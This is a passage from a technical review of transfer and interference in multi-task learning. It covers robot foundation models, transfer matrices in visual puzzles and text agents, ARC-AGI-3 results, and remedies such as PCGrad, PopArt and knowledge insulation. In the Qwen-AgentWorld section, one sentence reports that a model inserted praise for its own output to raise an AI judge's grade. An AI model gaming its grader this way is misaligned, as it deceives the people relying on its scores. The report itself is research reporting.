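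Robots can also be matched through their camera images. *UniLatent* (2026) trains an image encoder on about 100,000 pairs of simulated pictures so that different robots in the same situation produce similar vectors. A policy trained on one arm, the xArm, then needed only ten demonstrations on a Franka arm to succeed in 27 of 30 trials at closing a drawer, closing a box and wiping a table. These movements are simple, and a policy might learn much of them from ten demonstrations without the xArm data.

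Transfer also depends on which recordings are used. A 2026 study described by He and Xu found that broad variety helped with changes in appearance, while changes in the robot's body needed paired demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task in matching scenes. Selecting existing recordings on this basis improved transfer between real robots by 22.5%.

Collecting better target data may sometimes take less effort than using data from other robots. In another study from the survey, the number of different objects and places mattered much more than the number of demonstrations in each place. Four people collected data on this principle for one afternoon, and the resulting policy succeeded about 90% of the time in new surroundings. Claims that a million episodes from other robots save effort should be tested against an afternoon of well-planned recording.

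### The work that success rates hide

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, criticise the field from the viewpoint of people who install robots. Their "embodiment gap" is the difference between what robots can share, such as a model or dataset, and what a particular robot needs before it can act. Someone has to align the cameras, match the model's commands to the controller, adjust the grip and stop the robot when it does something dangerous. Two systems with the same success rate may need very different amounts of this work.

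A common action format removes only some of the differences between robots. The same command to move the gripper slightly forward can make one robot press harder than another, which matters little when pushing a drawer shut but can ruin an attempt to insert a plug. A model also can't predict how much an object will slip between the gripper's fingers from the lengths of the arm's segments.

Domae and colleagues checked what researchers had reported for nine groups of well-known methods, including RT-X, OpenVLA and π0. They could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven of the groups, or enough detail about calibration and set-up for three. They also sorted 21 groups of methods by where most of the remaining work lies, and none had safe stopping and recovery as its main concern. They take this to mean that researchers have not yet made safe stopping and recovery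 a central goal, not that the problem is solved.

They propose that papers list this work and, where possible, plot success against one measure of effort, such as the number of demonstrations on the new robot or the number of human interventions. The plot would show whether a model works after five demonstrations or only after 400. It resembles the learning curves that Taylor and Stone recommended for transfer in 2009, though the horizontal axis could be human labour.

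This criticism matters less when researchers compare two policies on the same calibrated robot, with the same rules for when a person steps in, because the hidden work is the same for both and largely cancels out of the difference. The 48.5-point gain of RT-2-X over RT-2 can therefore be real even if preparing the robot took weeks. The criticism matters much more for the claim that a general model lets people deploy a new robot with little work.

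### How far the evidence reaches

He and Xu graded one transfer claim from each of 185 papers. They call a comparison controlled if the two policies differ only in what was transferred and use the same amount of target data. They then checked whether each paper reports the number of trials or training runs and how much the results varied.

| Source of transfer | Claims graded | Controlled comparison | Controlled, with variation reported |
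|---|---|---|---|
| Other robot bodies | 31 | 27 | 1 |
| People | 28 | 18 | 1 |
| The web | 45 | 30 | 4 |

Most of these studies make a sensible comparison, but very few show how reliable it is. He and Xu also found no case of an independent group repeating any of the 185 comparisons. One person did most of the grading, and the papers are a selection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, one claim in 31 is very few when the answer often depends on differences of a few points.

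Results also varied between laboratories. In the Open X-Embodiment tests, teams at Stanford and Berkeley both evaluated the Bridge tasks on a WidowX arm. RT-2-X succeeded 50% of the time at Stanford, 10 points more than RT-1, but 30% of the time at Berkeley, where it had no lead. Differences in tasks, lighting or camera position could explain this, as could chance. If only one laboratory had run the tests, the conclusion about RT-2-X, the larger model, would have depended on which one.

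Finally, the training data usually include recordings from the target robot. RT-1-X and RT-2-X trained on recordings from the robots in their main tests. Doshi and colleagues deliberately gave more weight to the five datasets closest to their tests, which made up 68% of CrossFormer's training mixture. Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned on the nearest robot task alongside the human video. These experiments can show that outside data add to what a robot learns from its own recordings. They provide much less evidence about robots that have no recordings, and O'Neill and colleagues state that they did not study new robots.

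## Tests on domains left out of training

Researchers can also leave the target domain out of training. Some take an existing model, train it further on one domain, and compare its scores on other domains before and after. Others test finished models on tasks that the developers probably did not train them for. The before-and-after comparison measures transfer much better, because only the extra training changes.

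### Visual puzzles

Gym-V, from March 2026, is a collection of 179 computer-generated visual puzzles and games. For their transfer matrix, Meng and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on one category at a time. The categories include tracing paths through a grid (algorithmic), rotating objects mentally (cognition), and finding the smallest circle around a set of points (geometry). The first row below gives the scores out of 100 before training, and the other rows give the changes after training.

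| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
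| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Training on one category raised the score on another in 25 of 30 cases. Transfer breadth, the sum of the gains from training on a given category, is highest for cognition (33.1) and lowest for geometry (17.1). Meng and colleagues suggest that cognition tasks exercise many skills, such as completing patterns and planning several steps ahead, while most geometry tasks only require estimating one quantity from a picture.

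Cognition drops to fifth place as a training source when each category's gain on itself is excluded. This ranking understates how well cognition transfers, because cognition scores rose a lot whatever the model trained on, and cognition is the only source not credited with those gains. When the sources are compared separately for each target, cognition was the best or second-best outside source for every category except logic, where it was the worst.

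About three quarters of the gains between categories are in the cognition and logic columns, and training on any of the categories improved both. Training on puzzles raised logic scores slightly more than training on other logic tasks did. This suggests that much of the gain came from abilities that tasks in every category require, such as reading the picture carefully or giving the answer in the expected form, and less from particular reasoning skills.

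Geometry training did the most harm, cutting the puzzle score from 7.5 to 4.1. Meng and colleagues think this training teaches the model to read an answer directly from the picture, which fails when a task requires step-by-step work, but they did not test this explanation. Each category had only two test environments, and the matrix does not show variation between training runs, so changes of about a point may be noise.

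### Games

Meng and colleagues built a second matrix from four games that take many moves. In FrozenLake, the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
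| 2048 | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Minesweeper | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| Sokoban | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

Training on each of the other games raised the model's FrozenLake score a lot. Apart from FrozenLake, training on one game never raised the score on another by as much as 10 points, although training directly on Minesweeper and Sokoban raised their own scores by 41 and 26 points. A model that scores 0.3 in a game as simple as FrozenLake may be failing at something basic, such as making valid moves, which it could learn from any of the games.

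The matrix could also look quite different if it were measured with different prompts. In separate experiments with Gym-V, the model hardly improved at Sokoban unless the prompt included the rules, and adding captions that described the picture sped up learning in all four environments tested.

### Agents in text environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models that act through text. They used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld), and BabyAI's grid worlds. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

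| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

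On average, training added 41 points in the environment the model trained on and 3.4 points in the others. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, gaining 51 and 3.3 points. The agents generalised much better within one environment than across environments. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose by 60 points.

The largest gain between environments, from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly came from learning to write better search queries. In an example that Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained agent pasted its whole instruction into the shop's search bar and picked an irrelevant item. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and found the right item. Both environments require this skill, so the gain is unlikely to come from formatting alone.

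The largest loss is harder to explain. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent learns to rely on the list and then does badly without one. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after BabyAI training. Either the effect depends on the size of the model, or results vary widely between training runs.

One network could learn several environments well, even though training on one did little to improve its performance on the others. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell by just 0.2 points. Training on all five environments together gave about the same final results as training on them one after another.

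### Predicting how a computer will respond

A test from June 2026 found much more even gains. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to simulate an agent's environment. The model reads what has happened so far and the agent's latest action, then predicts the reply from the terminal, search engine or other tool. An AI judge compares the prediction with the real reply and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, and the team converts the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. These scores measure how well the model predicts an environment, not whether it can complete a task there.

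The team trained one model by reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. The last column gives the scores of the standard Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of the same size that was not trained to predict environments.

| Domain | Before training | After 100 steps on terminal data | Change | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 | 46.1 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 | 47.6 |
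| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 | 26.0 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 | 57.9 |

The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how software behaves but may be enough to learn how to present an answer. The training reward also came mainly from an AI judge using the same five criteria, so the model could learn what such a judge scores highly in any domain. The team saw the model insert praise for its own output to raise its grade, and took several measures against this.

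The Qwen Team argues that the gains reflect general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. It points out that terminal commands and tool calls differ in their syntax, in how they represent system state, and in the structure of the replies. A model that had only learned the layout of terminal output would have no advantage in predicting the result of a tool call. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from copying a specific layout, but they could still come from more general habits, such as giving a complete reply without commentary.

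The gains could also reflect skill that the model family already had. The in-house version used as the starting point scored well below the standard model on terminal data and tool calls, and after training it almost exactly matched the standard model on both. But the trained model scored well above the standard one on web search and software engineering. Terminal data can't have taught it what a search engine would return, so the search gain probably came from better use of facts it had already learned.

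The team also measured task success, which is stronger evidence than a judge's grades. It trained the same in-house version to predict environments, then tested it as an agent without further fine-tuning. On two benchmarks of everyday digital work that this training did not cover, its scores rose from 53.6 to 64.9 and from 39.8 to 49.4. But the standard model scores 65.4 and 47.9 on these benchmarks, so other training had already brought a model from the same family to about this level. Training the in-house version on an unrelated subject, such as mathematics, would show how much of the gain depends on learning to predict environments.

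Counting invalid answers would help to separate learning the answer format from getting better at the task. Suppose half of a model's answers are valid and 40% of those are correct, for a score of 20%. If training makes every answer valid but the share of valid answers that are correct stays at 40%, the score doubles to 40%, although the model has learned nothing about the task itself.

### Three finished models on six kinds of task

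MultiNet v1.0, a benchmark from December 2025, counts invalid answers separately. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* reports MultiNet tests of GPT-5, the robot model π0, and Magma, a generalist trained on images, software interfaces, videos and robot control. The tasks covered robot control, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, physical common sense, object recognition, questions about 3D scenes, and function calling, where the model has to issue correct commands to software.

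| Model | Results | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Best on all the language and image tasks, and lowest error on robot actions | Long explanations where the task required a label or number |
| Magma | In between on language and image tasks, with large errors on robot actions | Coordinates where the task required words |
| π0 | Close to 0% on language and image tasks, with more than 90% of answers invalid | The fragment "increa" repeated over and over |

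All three models did badly at Overcooked. The two players have 36 possible combinations of moves, and π0 mostly chose the same two combinations, whatever was on the screen. The developers took GPT-5's function-calling score, 37.38%, from a public leaderboard instead of running the test themselves.

The paper takes π0's collapse as evidence that training on robot actions destroys language ability. That may be right, but the collapse could also have come from the way π0 was tested. π0 has no text output of its own, so to test it on language, the developers copied the weights of its backbone into PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which π0 was built, and kept PaliGemma's original output layer. Robot training had changed the backbone but not that layer, so the backbone may still have contained knowledge about images that the layer could no longer turn into words. Training a new output layer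 on the frozen backbone would have tested this.

GPT-5's success with robot actions is also less impressive because its prompt included the minimum, maximum and mean of many of the numbers it had to predict. A model that stays close to the mean makes fairly small errors even if it ignores the camera image. The developers compared predictions with recorded actions instead of running the models on a robot, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could control one.

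Comparing these models with each other doesn't measure transfer either, because GPT-5, Magma and π0 differ in size, design and training data, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-5 was trained on. Which tasks count as unfamiliar also varies by model, because the robot recordings came from Open X-Embodiment, a common source of training data for robot models.

These results are all from 2024 and 2025 models, which newer ones have overtaken. Physical Intelligence has since moved on to π0.7, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

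### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The change has been even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
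|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures are from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so that the model can build on earlier work.

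GPT-6 Astra solved most of the test without the set-up that Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits for the higher September score. The set-up matters a great deal, but it supplies memory, not solutions to the games. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

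These scores are strong evidence of generality, since the model worked out the games without instructions, but they don't show where that ability came from. Measuring transfer from computer code to these games, for example, would require a second model trained on everything except code. Without that comparison, GPT-6 Astra's success could come from code, practice on similar games, a larger network, or more computation before each move. In the standard set-up, more computation alone raised its score from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, with the same weights.

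Outsiders can't rule out practice on similar games, which would be a much less surprising explanation than transfer from distant domains. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but complains that little is known about how it works or how robust its abilities are.

Results from smaller developers also make it doubtful that a high score requires a frontier model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. This score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's, because the competition may have used different games and the software may itself contain a pretrained network.

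Retraining a frontier model without one domain would cost about as much as training it the first time. Researchers could instead train small models with and without code, or with and without other games, and compare their scores on ARC-AGI-3. The models would have to be large enough to solve at least some of the games, because if both versions scored close to zero, as frontier models did in March, researchers would learn nothing about transfer.

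## Why tasks interfere, and which remedies work

Training on BabyAI cut a text agent's WebShop score by 18 points, but the scores alone could not show why. Researchers have proposed several causes of interference: conflicting gradients, losses or rewards of very different sizes, too little capacity, uneven learning speeds, and forgetting. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, a larger network adds capacity but does not stop a game with huge rewards from dominating training.

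### Gradients that point in opposing directions

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. In joint training, the program adds up the gradients of all the tasks and takes one step for the sum. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

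$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert} < 0$$

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradients are (1, 2) for task 1 and (2, −4) for task 2. Lowering the first weight helps both tasks, but lowering the second helps task 1 and harms task 2. The dot product g₁·g₂ is 2 − 8 = −6, and the product of the gradients' lengths is 10, so the cosine is −0.6. Gradient descent on the summed loss uses the sum of the gradients, (3, −2). With a step size of 0.01, it lowers the loss on task 2 by about 0.14 but raises the loss on task 1 by about 0.01.

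This step lowers the total loss, which is the goal of joint training. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that conflict is harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then sets the direction of the step, and the curvature means that the dominant task improves less than its gradient predicts while the other task worsens more.

The evidence for this explanation comes from the first 100 training iterations on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout, and the other conditions usually held until the network began to solve the second task. These results fit the explanation, but two tasks are a small sample.

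Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2$$

In the example, g₁′ is (1, 2) + 0.3 × (2, −4) = (1.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to g₂. The same operation turns g₂ into (3.2, −1.6), and the new sum is (4.8, −0.8). The table shows the approximate change in each loss for a step size of 0.01.

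| Update | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | +0.010 | −0.140 | −0.130 |
| After surgery | −0.032 | −0.128 | −0.160 |
| After surgery, shortened to the length of the ordinary sum | −0.024 | −0.095 | −0.119 |

After gradient surgery, both tasks improve. The total loss falls further than with the ordinary sum of gradients, but only because the new update is longer. When the two updates are the same length, surgery lowers the total loss slightly less, so it mainly shifts improvement from task 2 to task 1.

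In Meta-World, one network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger set. The same network without PCGrad learned less than half of each set. Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger one.

The theory behind PCGrad is weaker than these results. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

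### Rewards and losses of different size

One task can also dominate training even when no gradients conflict. In reinforcement learning, larger returns usually produce larger updates. If one game gives 1 point for a success and another gives 1,000, the second can have about a thousand times as much influence on the shared weights.

A common fix for differing reward scales is to clip all rewards to a small range. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, explain why clipping is not enough. It changes the goal, because an agent may then prefer many small rewards to a few large ones. Even after clipping, games with frequent rewards produce larger returns than games with rare ones, and returns grow as the agent improves, so no fixed scale works throughout training.

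PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each task, and trains on the rescaled return (G − μ)/σ. When μ and σ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back to points. For example, with μ = 50 and σ = 10, an output of 1 means 60 points. If μ rises to 60 and σ to 20, the adjusted layer outputs 0 for the same situation, which still means 60 points.

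Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games and another on 30 DM Lab levels, with and without PopArt. The table gives the median human-normalised score for Atari and the mean for DM Lab, with each DM Lab score capped at 100%.

| Tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DM Lab | 60.6% | 73.5% |

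With the original rewards, the network without PopArt played the median game hardly better than a random policy. Rescaling with PopArt was enough to bring the median above human level, so the network clearly had the capacity for all 57 games. This is very strong evidence that unequal rewards can cause interference.

Gato's behaviour-cloning loss contains no rewards, so PopArt doesn't apply directly. Gato's imbalance arises because a text sequence has about thirty times as many tokens that count towards the loss as a block-stacking sequence. Developers can correct this by sampling some datasets more often or giving their losses more weight.

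### Can a weighted sum do as well?

PCGrad is one of several optimisers that compare or reweight the tasks' gradients during training. Two papers from 2022 question whether any of these optimisers are necessary.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest alternative, adding up all the losses with equal weight, along with standard techniques against overfitting, such as a penalty on large network weights. On three sets of image tasks and on Meta-World, no special optimiser consistently beat this plain sum. In one of the image sets, the two losses differed in size by a factor of about ten, so a moderate imbalance does not always cause harm.

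Kurin and colleagues' Meta-World result contradicts that of Yu and colleagues, probably because the baselines differed. Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience for training, penalised large weights and rescaled the rewards. They believe Yu and colleagues' baseline did badly because it lacked reward rescaling. If so, part of PCGrad's advantage came from correcting for differences in reward scale, which PopArt addresses more directly.

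The same paper also proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the tasks' weights at every step. In the numerical example, the update after surgery, (4.8, −0.8), equals 2.2 × g₁ + 1.3 × g₂. Giving task 1 about 1.7 times the weight of task 2 could have produced the same update.

Another of their tests casts doubt on conflict as the cause. GradDrop, a different special optimiser, randomly removes parts of the gradients that point in different directions for different tasks. A version that removed parts at random, without checking for conflict, did about as well at recognising 40 attributes of faces. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting, which methods that need less computation also do.

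PCGrad is much slower than the plain sum of the task losses. On the face images, it took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. PCGrad's average success there was slightly but not significantly higher. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out that the plain sum does worse in settings they did not test.

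Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the task weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the examples. Plotting the two languages' losses against each other gave a trade-off curve, along which one language improves only if the other gets worse. Every special optimiser they tested ended up on this curve rather than beyond it. In most runs, the task weights these optimisers assigned barely changed during training.

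The special optimisers did worse on French and Romanian, where French had 41 million examples and Romanian had only about 610,000. They settled near equal weights for the two languages, whereas a split of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best test results on both at once.

Xin and colleagues also explain how a new optimiser can seem better than it is. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Changing where this grid of rates starts caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore doesn't make up for a badly tuned baseline.

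In theory, a weighted sum of task losses can still miss a good compromise if the trade-off curve bulges toward higher losses. Suppose a network can reach losses of (1, 5), (5, 1) or (3.2, 3.2) on two tasks. With equal weights, the totals are 6, 6 and 6.4, so the balanced solution is not chosen, and any other weights favour one of the extremes even more. The curve can't have this shape if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), but those of neural networks are not. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses weighted sums theoretically. A special optimiser could in principle find such a compromise, but those that Xin and colleagues tested on translation found none that a weighted sum had missed.

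The two 2022 papers show that a special optimiser should be compared with a well-tuned weighted sum of the task losses. They do not show that tuning the weights alone would remove the interference in a model like Gato, because neither paper trained one network on text, images and robot control together.

### Too little capacity, and modalities that stall

Tasks compete for capacity when a network has too few parameters to represent all of them well. DeepMind suspected this was why its Atari-only model beat Gato. Khandelwal and colleagues use capacity coefficients to describe the same effect for text, images and audio.

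The obvious remedy is a larger network, and Xin and colleagues compared this with using special optimisers. The optimisers compute a separate gradient for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Making the network four times as deep, which raised it from 120 to 187 million parameters, slowed training about as much. The deeper network improved the whole trade-off curve, so both languages could get better at once. But a deeper network would probably also improve a model trained on a single language, so this result doesn't show that the languages interfered less, only that the extra compute was more useful for a larger network than for special optimisers.

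Sometimes a network has enough capacity for all its tasks, and the difficulty is doing well on new data. In the face experiment, Kurin and colleagues removed the protection against overfitting, and training on the plain sum of the task losses then quickly drove the training loss of all 40 tasks towards its minimum. The network could fit every task, but doing well on new faces was harder.

A model can also learn modalities at different speeds. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained jointly on speech and text, progress on speech stalled. They compare such stalls to coordinate ascent, which improves one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. A stall may happen because the summed gradient mostly reduces the loss on whichever modality is improving fastest.

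Aghajanyan and colleagues found that stalls were rarer in larger models and closely related to the scaling-law exponent that determines how fast the penalty for limited model size shrinks. They found no relation to the exponent for limited data. This suggests that limited capacity causes the stalls, although a correlation between runs can't prove it.

Sudden spikes in gradient size, a sign of unstable training, were more common in larger models and when the modalities competed more strongly. Developers who use a larger model to reduce stalls may therefore have to take more care to keep training stable.

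### Do experts keep modalities apart?

If tasks interfere because they share weights, giving them separate weights should help. Developers often expect a mixture of experts to do this automatically, with the router sending each modality to different experts. Khandelwal and colleagues give this as one reason for using the design, but the routers in their models did not separate modalities this way.

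Khandelwal and colleagues counted how often each modality used each expert and compared the resulting distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the largest model, the difference was 0.003 between text and images and 0.003 to 0.004 between text and audio. Both differences stayed below 0.03 at every model size and shrank as the models grew. They occurred mostly in the layers closest to the output.

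Including experts in a network therefore does not by itself keep modalities from interfering with each other. In these models, text, images and audio competed within the same experts, which is consistent with the negative capacity coefficients.

Another appendix of the same paper suggests the opposite, that routing "effectively isolates the modalities". The evidence is a set of runs in which replacing some image data with audio hardly changed the loss on text. But every run used 100 billion text tokens and 50 billion other tokens, so the runs could show whether images harm text more than audio does, but not whether adding the other data harms text. The routing counts are more direct evidence, and they show no isolation.

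Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that the load-balancing loss, which penalises a router for overusing some experts, is partly responsible. Its effect may depend on where developers require the balance to hold. Text and images can still use different experts if the balance only has to hold across a mixed batch, but if it has to hold within each sequence, even a text-only sequence has to use all the experts.

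The routers in ERNIE 5.0 and *Beyond Language Modeling* separated the modalities to some extent. But the experts' specialisation doesn't prove that interference fell, because the modalities still share attention layers and other parts of the model.

### Forgetting during robot training

A pretrained image-and-text model can lose some of its knowledge when developers train it on robot actions. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied this in π0. Its action expert starts from random weights, and in ordinary training the expert's gradients flow back into the pretrained backbone. At first these gradients are a poor guide to what the backbone should learn, but they still change it. In one trial, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

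Damage to the backbone matters because the action expert has no other source of information about the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes this point about π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another robot model. The expert can't tell a spoon from a cup, for example, if the backbone no longer distinguishes them.

Freezing the backbone prevents all forgetting, but it also keeps the backbone from learning anything about robots. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance with a frozen backbone.

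Their solution, knowledge insulation, is the separation that π0.7 also uses: the backbone learns from FAST tokens alone, without gradients from the action expert. The two parts meet only in the attention layers, where the output for the action tokens becomes

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

V_b and V_a are the values computed by the backbone and the expert, and P_ab and P_aa are the attention weights on them. The stop-gradient operator sg leaves its input unchanged but treats it as a constant in gradient computation. The method also applies sg to the backbone's keys. *FineART* (2026), which uses the method for a two-armed robot, derives that the gradient of the expert's loss with respect to the backbone's parameters is then zero.

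Knowledge insulation controls which parameters each loss can change. Adjusting the loss weights can't do this. Setting the weight of the expert's loss to zero would protect the backbone, but the expert would learn nothing.

Driess and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical model that let the gradients through, and found that shielding helped, though not equally in every test. The unprotected model followed instructions less well when the task was to put particular objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar room. At clearing a table, the unprotected model did well when trained on a single type of robot but completed less of the task when trained on many types.

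The gain in training speed comes instead from the token loss. π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing tables, but π0-FAST, which learns only from FAST tokens and has no action expert, learned as quickly as the insulated model. The action expert's advantage is faster action, as π0-FAST took twice as long to clear a table.

Knowledge insulation did not clearly outperform other methods on every benchmark. On DROID, a standard set of real-robot tasks, it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance. On a set of long simulated tasks, it succeeded 85.8% of the time, while a rival method reached 94.5%. Training with both losses also takes about 20% more compute, but compared with π0, the faster learning more than offsets this.

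Driess and colleagues infer that the expert's gradients damage the backbone, but they did not measure the conflict between gradients. A version that generated actions with the backbone's own weights, and so needed very few new ones, followed instructions better than π0, which supports their explanation. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, provides some independent support. Its developers found that training the backbone directly on the action expert's loss made its representations less reliable, so they adopted insulation too.

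These tests are better evidence of forgetting than π0's collapse on the language tasks in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, because a mismatched output layer may have caused that collapse.

### Continuing to train on web data

Developers can also include captions, image questions and other web data in robot training, so that the backbone keeps training on the kinds of tasks it has already learned. Driess and colleagues found that this partly substitutes for shielding. In several tests, a model trained partly on web data followed instructions well even without the stop-gradient. Removing the web data hurt instruction following most in the unshielded model, while the shielded one became only slightly worse at clearing tables.

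Web data mattered more when a robot had to move objects that were missing from its training data. Shielding can preserve what the backbone has already learned about such objects, but the robot recordings provide no further training on them.

The RT-2-X results suggest a smaller effect. Among models that started from the same pretrained weights, the one that kept training on web data did slightly better with unfamiliar objects and surroundings but slightly worse on skills from another robot.

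Even with both remedies, Driess and colleagues' model sometimes ignored instructions, which they think was probably due to the robot data. If every recording of a dirty plate shows the robot putting it in the sink, a model can predict the action from the picture alone, without learning to use the instruction. Recording the same scene with different instructions would address this more directly than changing the gradients.
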